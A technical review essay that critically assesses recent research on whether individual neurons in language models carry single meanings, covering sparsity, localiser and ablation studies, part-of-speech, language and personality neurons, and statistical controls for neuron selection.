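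Nanda is also concerned, according to Hindustan Times, that a researcher may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that nothing is missing. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it is active together with another neuron. Even if Cammarata's figures were right, 2–4% of the poles and the effects of such combinations would still be unexplained.

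Other critics are harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how a network computes its output.

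### The technical companion

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It groups a neuron's activations into modes, according to which other parts of the network drive the neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons have only one mode, or one mode with by far the largest effect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

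They also tested how much weak activations matter. The model is a mixture of experts, which divides each feed-forward block into many smaller blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, at least for average performance. But a small average rise in loss can hide a much larger rise on a few kinds of text, just as the average hid large effects on particular scene classes in the work of Zhou and colleagues.

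Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A model that read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

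These tests are a clear advance on judging whether examples look alike, but the 95% is easier to reach than it sounds, because random text is a poor test of whether a description is too broad. If a neuron responds only to paper titles and its description says "titles of any kind", a random passage will rarely contain a section title to show the mistake. The test with simulated activations is stricter, since a description that is too broad will predict activity where the neuron is inactive.

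### Sparsity in other models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. For each one, the group measured how many neurons the model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
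|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As models get larger, the share of neurons needed falls (from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3), but the total number needed rises. By this standard, a full account of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve 286,000 neurons, even if each had one clear meaning, which the experiment doesn't test.

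Work by inneratom-ai raises doubts about measuring neuron selectivity in a mixture of experts. A router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons may look selective merely because they receive similar tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. These are the first published results of a little-known group, so they need confirmation.

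### Judging a neuron by its output

A neuron can look polysemantic when judged by the inputs that activate it, yet have a consistent effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a question about password-cracking software and in one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which fits the first question because the software is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

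A neuron adds the same outgoing weights whatever activates it, with the sign reversed when its activation is negative. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron might still contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another, so this finding doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. It also doesn't explain why the neuron became active.

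Their results on facts support a weaker claim than the idea of knowledge neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### What each side would have to show

To support the 90% figure, Goodfire would have to define what counts as one meaning before looking at the neurons, and have independent raters apply the definition to a random sample from every layer. The raters should test each description on near misses, such as section titles for a neuron that supposedly responds to paper titles. They should also judge random mixtures of neurons alongside single neurons, without being told which are mixtures. If they found one main meaning in most of the mixtures too, the definition would be too loose. Tigges and colleagues already use random directions as baselines in their analysis of circuits,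 and the audit of Qwen3-32B needs similar baselines. For GPT-2 XL, scoring new descriptions with the 2023 method would show how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better descriptions.

Defenders of superposition would have to show that networks use combinations of neurons with unrelated meanings. The circuit that introduced the idea was in InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses the combination. He also says he knows of no other published example of such a circuit. The three neurons for "social security" are a natural test case. If a later layer adds up their activations, ablating all three should hurt predictions after "social security" much more than after phrases that activate only one of them.

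The meanings would also need unrelated origins, since Cammarata could otherwise attribute them to recursive generalisation. The Pythia models are well suited to this test because their developers published copies from many stages of training. Researchers could follow the "prime factors" neuron through these copies to see whether its responses to other phrases grew out of an earlier meaning or appeared independently.

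## Selecting and ablating language and grammar neurons in recent models

A group of neurons can matter to a concept even if no neuron in it has a single meaning. In several recent studies of large language models, researchers therefore select many neurons at once, using a design from neuroscience. They find the neurons that respond most to a concept, set them to zero, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random neurons. The differences are often large, but random neurons are a weak baseline.

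### The language localiser

Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used this kind of comparison, called a localiser, on 18 language models. They selected the units in the layers' output vectors that best distinguished sentences from non-words. Ablating these units caused "drastic deficits" in language tasks, while ablating random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language areas better than random units did.

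Sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning, all of which lists of non-words lack. A unit that responds to any of these could pass the test, and so could a unit that is more active on ordinary text. The experiment is good evidence that the selected units matter for language tasks, but it doesn't show which part of language they are involved in.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for social understanding, and found them in only some models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this extension in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), using 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, five of which also process images. They contrasted ten stories about a mistaken belief with ten about an outdated photograph to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others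 believe. They contrasted hard sums with easy ones to find units for mathematics.

They then zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from zeroing two sets of control units, random ones and those with the lowest activation on the task. Zeroing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the lowest-activation units reduced accuracy significantly more than zeroing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units from the mathematics contrast reduced accuracy more than zeroing those from the theory-of-mind contrast.

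Scoring differences may explain part of the contrast with the earlier results. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the scores the model gave to the candidate answers. Jamaa and colleagues instead had the model generate an answer, which changes only if the scores shift enough to put another candidate first. Their test is therefore less sensitive, but this can't explain why ablating the mathematics units did more damage to theory of mind.

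Zeroing the lowest units may cause damage because their activations are far from zero. Activations in a layer's output vector can be negative, so if "lowest" means most negative, setting these units to zero may be a large change. Twenty stories are also very few for ranking so many units. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this way of selecting units than against the existence of specialised units.

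### Neurons for languages and parts of speech

Other researchers select neurons for one language, as Tang and colleagues did in an influential 2024 study. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes these as the neurons whose probability of being active is most specific to one language. A neuron active on 40% of words in French text and 1% of words in any other language would rank high, while one active on 40% of words in every language would not. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found with a sparse probe is similar.

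Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that influence whether the model's next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The model has 32 layers, each with 14,336 neurons in the hidden layer of its feed-forward block, for a total of 458,752.

The test material was beginnings of sentences from the British National Corpus. Most beginnings allow several parts of speech, so Saki Norouzi and colleagues had another model complete each one ten times. They kept only those where the original next word and all ten completions had the same part of speech. They then selected neurons as follows:

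1. For each beginning, score every neuron by integrated gradients and keep the top 5% in each layer.
2. For each part of speech, keep the 100 neurons per layer that are in the top 5% most often.
3. Apply a chi-squared test, which measures how far a neuron's counts for the four parts of speech depart from the proportions in the data. Keep the neurons with a p-value below 0.05.

This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled all of them together and counted how often the predicted word changed its part of speech. They used 200 beginnings for each part of speech. For comparison, they also disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

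| Part of speech | Changed after ablating selected neurons | Changed after ablating random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The selected neurons clearly matter to the model's predictions, but the evidence that they are grammar neurons is much weaker, because the first two steps select neurons for their influence on the output, whatever the part of speech. Only the chi-squared test removes neurons that are equally important for all four parts of speech, and it is lenient. The selection used half of the data, or about 1,000 beginnings each for nouns and verbs, 250 for adjectives and 150 for adverbs. The next table shows invented counts for one neuron.

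| | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 150 |
| Beginnings with the neuron in the top 5% | 500 | 420 | 100 | 60 |
| Count expected from the proportions in the data | 450 | 450 | 112.5 | 67.5 |

The test squares the difference between each count and the expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. The sum here is 9.8, above the threshold of 7.8, so the neuron counts as significantly associated with part of speech. Yet it is among the most important neurons for 50% of the nouns and at least 40% of the words in each other part of speech.

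The published counts suggest that many of the neurons are of this general kind. The second step would have left 400 neurons per layer if each part of speech had its own 100. It left only about 207 on average, so many neurons were in the top 100 for more than one part of speech. The chi-squared test then kept 5,228 of 6,623 neurons, or 79%. If none of them were associated with part of speech, about 330 would still be expected to pass at this threshold.

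The ablation also can't show whether the neurons matter for grammar specifically or for the model in general, because it disables the neurons for all four parts of speech together. A better test would disable only the verb neurons and check whether this impairs verbs more than nouns. The measure also counts any change of part of speech, so a model that produced nonsense after the ablation would score high.

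Saki Norouzi and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the part of speech from which of the selected neurons had high attribution scores on a given beginning. The classifiers' average accuracy was 84%, and 97 neurons in the last layer were enough for 91%. But an attribution score comes from the gradient of the model's prediction, so it already depends on the word the model is about to produce. This is especially true in the last layers, where neurons act almost directly on the choice of word and where the classifiers did best. The accuracy is therefore not evidence that the neurons' activations alone reveal the part of speech.

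### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

Testing an ablation on two languages shows whether the damage is specific to one of them, which a comparison with random neurons doesn't show. If a group of neurons serves Chinese in particular, ablating it should hurt the model's Chinese much more than its English. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports this test on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and Chen used 44 matched sentences in each language, 32 for selecting neurons and 12 for testing. They ranked feed-forward neurons by the product of gradient and activation, zeroed the top fraction and measured how much the model's loss rose in each language.

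On one pair of sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 10.7 nats per token in Chinese and by 0.5 in English. (A nat is a unit like the bit, but based on the natural logarithm.) The difference, 10.2, measures how specific the damage is to Chinese. In all 17 models, ablating the Chinese neurons raised the loss significantly more in Chinese than in English. Ablating the English neurons raised it significantly more in English than in Chinese in only five of them.

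Wu and colleagues also added the two differences together, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. They interpret this as evidence that ablation always hurts the targeted language more, but the sum can be positive even when one of the differences is negative. For Llama 3.1 70B, the differences were 8.8 for the Chinese neurons and −4.2 for the English ones, which add up to 4.6. Ablating the English neurons in that model apparently did more damage to Chinese than to English.

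The result also depended on how Wu and colleagues ranked the neurons. When they repeated the selection in nine of the models using the difference in activation between the two languages, the effect was significant in seven models for Chinese and seven for English. These equal counts mean that the asymmetry between the languages disappeared, although they say it "flips". The results better support their more cautious conclusion that most models have some language-specific neurons, but the ranking method affects which language seems to have them.

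The test uses only twelve sentences per language, and the second ranking covers only about half of the models. Still, it is stricter than a comparison with random neurons. Ablating neurons that are important for all text would do more damage than ablating random ones, but it would damage both languages. That may be what happened with the English neurons, since a model trained mostly on English could use the same neurons to process Chinese.

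### How selection shapes the result

Other parts of the audit show how a selection method can create a finding. Wu and colleagues searched for neurons that track the size of a number, using prompts with the numbers from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by their correlation with the number, the activation of every top neuron rose or fell steadily as the number increased. But a neuron that peaks at 20 and falls off evenly on both sides has a correlation of about zero, so it could not have ranked near the top. When they used a ranking that allowed for curves, they found neurons with such peaks in every model.

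Testing neurons on the data used to select them is another source of error. In one model, the average activations of the most selective neurons with and without their concept differed by about 6 standard deviations on the selection data. On new data, the difference fell to about 2, and for several concepts it was smaller than for made-up concepts. Some of this drop is expected, because selecting the highest of many scores favors those raised by chance.

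The main experiment tested steering, which adds a concept's direction to the layer's output vector to push the model towards the concept. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer, but this trend depended on three choices by Wu and colleagues, and correcting any one of them removed it. The choices were the layer, the measure of success, and a fixed setting for the strength of the push, which moved the representation by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. Steering worked at every size, but forcing the single most selective neuron to a high value made the output worse without bringing in the concept.

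### Average precision and personality traits

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, selected neurons for five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. They used the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one trait. For every neuron in the feed-forward hidden layers, they recorded the value before the non-linear function at the last token of each statement and measured the neuron's selectivity by average precision.

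To calculate a neuron's average precision for a concept such as extraversion, we rank the statements by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest. At each statement that has the concept, we compute the share of statements up to and including that one that have it. Average precision is the mean of these shares.

| Rank | Activation | About extraversion? | Share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | yes | 1/1 |
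| 2 | 1.4 | no | |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | no | |
| 5 | −0.5 | no | |

The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. It would be 1 if the two statements were in first and second place, and about 0.33 if they were in the last two. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so dividing them all by 1,000 would not change it. This makes it possible to compare neurons with different scales, but a neuron whose activation hardly varies can get a perfect score.

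Neurons can also score high by chance. There are ten ways to place two statements among five positions, so one in ten neurons with random activations would score 1. With 12 statements per trait among 60, a perfect score by chance is extremely unlikely, but a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons may still find fairly high scores that arose by chance.

Harada and Hamada report that the top 10% of neurons for different traits overlapped much less than random selections would. This is partly a result of how the neurons are scored. A neuron that ranks the extraversion statements highest must rank statements about other traits lower, so it is unlikely to score high for those traits as well.

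To push Llama 3 8B from one trait to another, they then set the target trait's neurons to very high values and the original trait's neurons to very low ones, both taken from the neurons' activations on the questionnaire. When they did this in layer 16, the prediction of a linear probe on the representation switched to the target trait in over 80% of trials for some traits.

The effect on the model's own answers was weaker. Harada and Hamada had the model name the trait that a statement belongs to, using a single label rather than free text. Changing neurons throughout the model switched the answer to the target trait in up to roughly 50% of trials, and the model often answered extraversion when the target was another trait. Changing neurons in layer 16 alone almost never produced the target answer, even though it was enough to shift the probe's output. The layer 16 results are the clearest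 evidence here that an intervention can control a probe's output without controlling the model's answer, though later layers may also have compensated for the change.

The experiment gives less evidence about whether the chosen neurons are special. Harada and Hamada changed the top 30% for each trait, about 4,300 neurons in a layer or 138,000 in the whole model. Five groups of that size add up to 150% of the neurons, so many neurons must be in more than one group. They also did not try the same change on random neurons. The high values came from statements about the target trait, so copying them into almost any large group of neurons might move the probe's output in the right direction.

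### Testing many neurons for significance

*ConceptTracer* gives each neuron two scores and tests how high a score could be by chance. Saliency is the mutual information between the neuron's activation and the concept, scaled between 0 and 1. Selectivity is the neuron's saliency for one concept divided by its total saliency for all concepts. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for heart disease and 0.1 each for obesity and depression, its selectivity for heart disease is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Adding concepts to the list can only lower this figure.

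The significance test works as follows:

1. Shuffle which example gets which set of concept labels. Each set stays together, so concepts that often occur together still do.
2. Recalculate the scores for every pair of a neuron and a concept, and note the highest.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the highest shuffled score equals or exceeds a pair's real score. The share of such cases is the pair's p-value.

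If the real score is 0.3 and the highest shuffled score reaches 0.3 in 20 of 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is 0.02. Using the highest score from each repetition corrects for the number of pairs tested. A Bonferroni correction then accounts for the use of two scores.

The correction matters because so many pairs of neurons and concepts are tested. The demonstration used TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on records of emergency patients, with 660 diagnoses as concepts. The representation tested has 192 neurons in each of the model's 24 layers, which makes about three million pairs. Without a correction, about 150,000 of them would pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. With the correction, fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. Sparse probes found only some of the best pairs and missed the most selective ones.

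A significant score rules out luck, but the neuron may still be tracking a related concept. For example, a neuron that tracks a patient's age would probably have a significant score for heart disease, because shuffling the diagnoses also breaks their link with age. Shuffled labels have the same weakness when used to check probes, since they can't reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut. The scores also come from activations alone, so they don't show whether TabPFN uses the neurons in its predictions.

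### A calibrated reading of a neuron

A control for the wording of the input comes from Wilam, who studied neurons for elements of the programming language Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for code. For the "for" loop, the method uses three sets of prompts:

- Set A has real loops, surrounded by code that varies as it does in ordinary programs.
- Set B has the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment or a name, with similar code around it.
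- Set C is ordinary code, chosen without regard to loops.

A neuron's score is its average activation on set A minus its average on set B, measured in units of its usual spread on set C at the same kind of position. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on loops and 3 on other uses of "for", with a usual spread of 0.5. Its score is 2/0.5, or 4. Another neuron averages 50 and 46 with a spread of 10, so its score is 0.4, although its raw difference is twice as large.

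Wilam compares set B to Hewitt and Liang's control task because set B removes whatever the word alone accounts for. But set B is the more direct control for a neuron search, because it keeps the word the same and changes its role, while a control task changes the labels.

Wilam generates all the prompts twice to see how much the scores change by chance. For 188 elements of Python, the two sets of scores agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means the same pattern. Nine checks then test the method itself. Two of them, which can stop the analysis, look for a pattern where none should exist, for example after shuffling the labels of sets A and B. OpenCoder passed both on all 31 elements tested. In another check, changing the mixture of surrounding code typically moved the scores more than twice as much as generating new prompts did, so the selected neurons are partly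 specific to the kind of code in the prompts.

To test whether the model uses the neurons, Wilam zeroed the top 5% for each of 16 elements and measured the loss where Python's grammar determines the next token. For comparison, Wilam also zeroed each of 200 random groups of the same size. By the end of the main training, zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random ones. A rise of 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 elements.

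But the neurons selected for the "for" loop also scored high for many other Python elements, at up to five times the rate expected by chance. Some of the damage from ablating them may come from removing neurons that the model needs for Python in general. Ablating the neurons for a different element and measuring the loss on loops would show how much.

### Neurons matched for activity

If ablating the selected neurons has a much larger effect than ablating random ones, the selected neurons may serve the concept, or they may just be more active or more important than most. Zeroing a neuron with an activation of 10 removes much more than zeroing one with an activation of 0.01, and Tigges and colleagues found in one model that most feed-forward activations are weak enough to remove with little effect. A random 1% of neurons will therefore consist mostly of weakly active neurons, and ablating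 them will change little.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if a researcher selects neurons for grammar.

| Test | Neurons serve grammar | Neurons are important in general |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate selected neurons, measure grammar | large damage | large damage |
| Ablate random neurons, measure grammar | little damage | little damage |
| Ablate matched neurons, measure grammar | little damage | large damage |
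| Ablate selected neurons, measure an unrelated ability | little damage | large damage |

Only the last two rows distinguish the explanations. To find matched neurons, the researcher would pair each selected neuron with an unselected one from the same layer that has a similar average activation and a similar effect on the output. That effect must be measured on text that doesn't depend on the concept. If neurons were matched by their effect on grammar, ablating the matched group would, by design, do as much damage as ablating the selected one.

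Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected neurons by attribution, which favours neurons with a steep gradient as well as active ones, so comparison neurons matched for activity alone would not be enough. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* came closer to a suitable comparison by also ablating neurons with a high average impact across all inputs, which made almost no difference.

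An unrelated ability to use as a control is easier to find for some concepts than for others. English can serve as the control for Chinese, and adverbs for verbs. A control for the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues is much harder to find, because a language model receives almost every task as text. If ablating these units lowered scores on arithmetic problems written in words, the model might have lost its ability to calculate or only its ability to read the question. Sums written in digits would be a better test, though the model still has to process them as a sequence of tokens.
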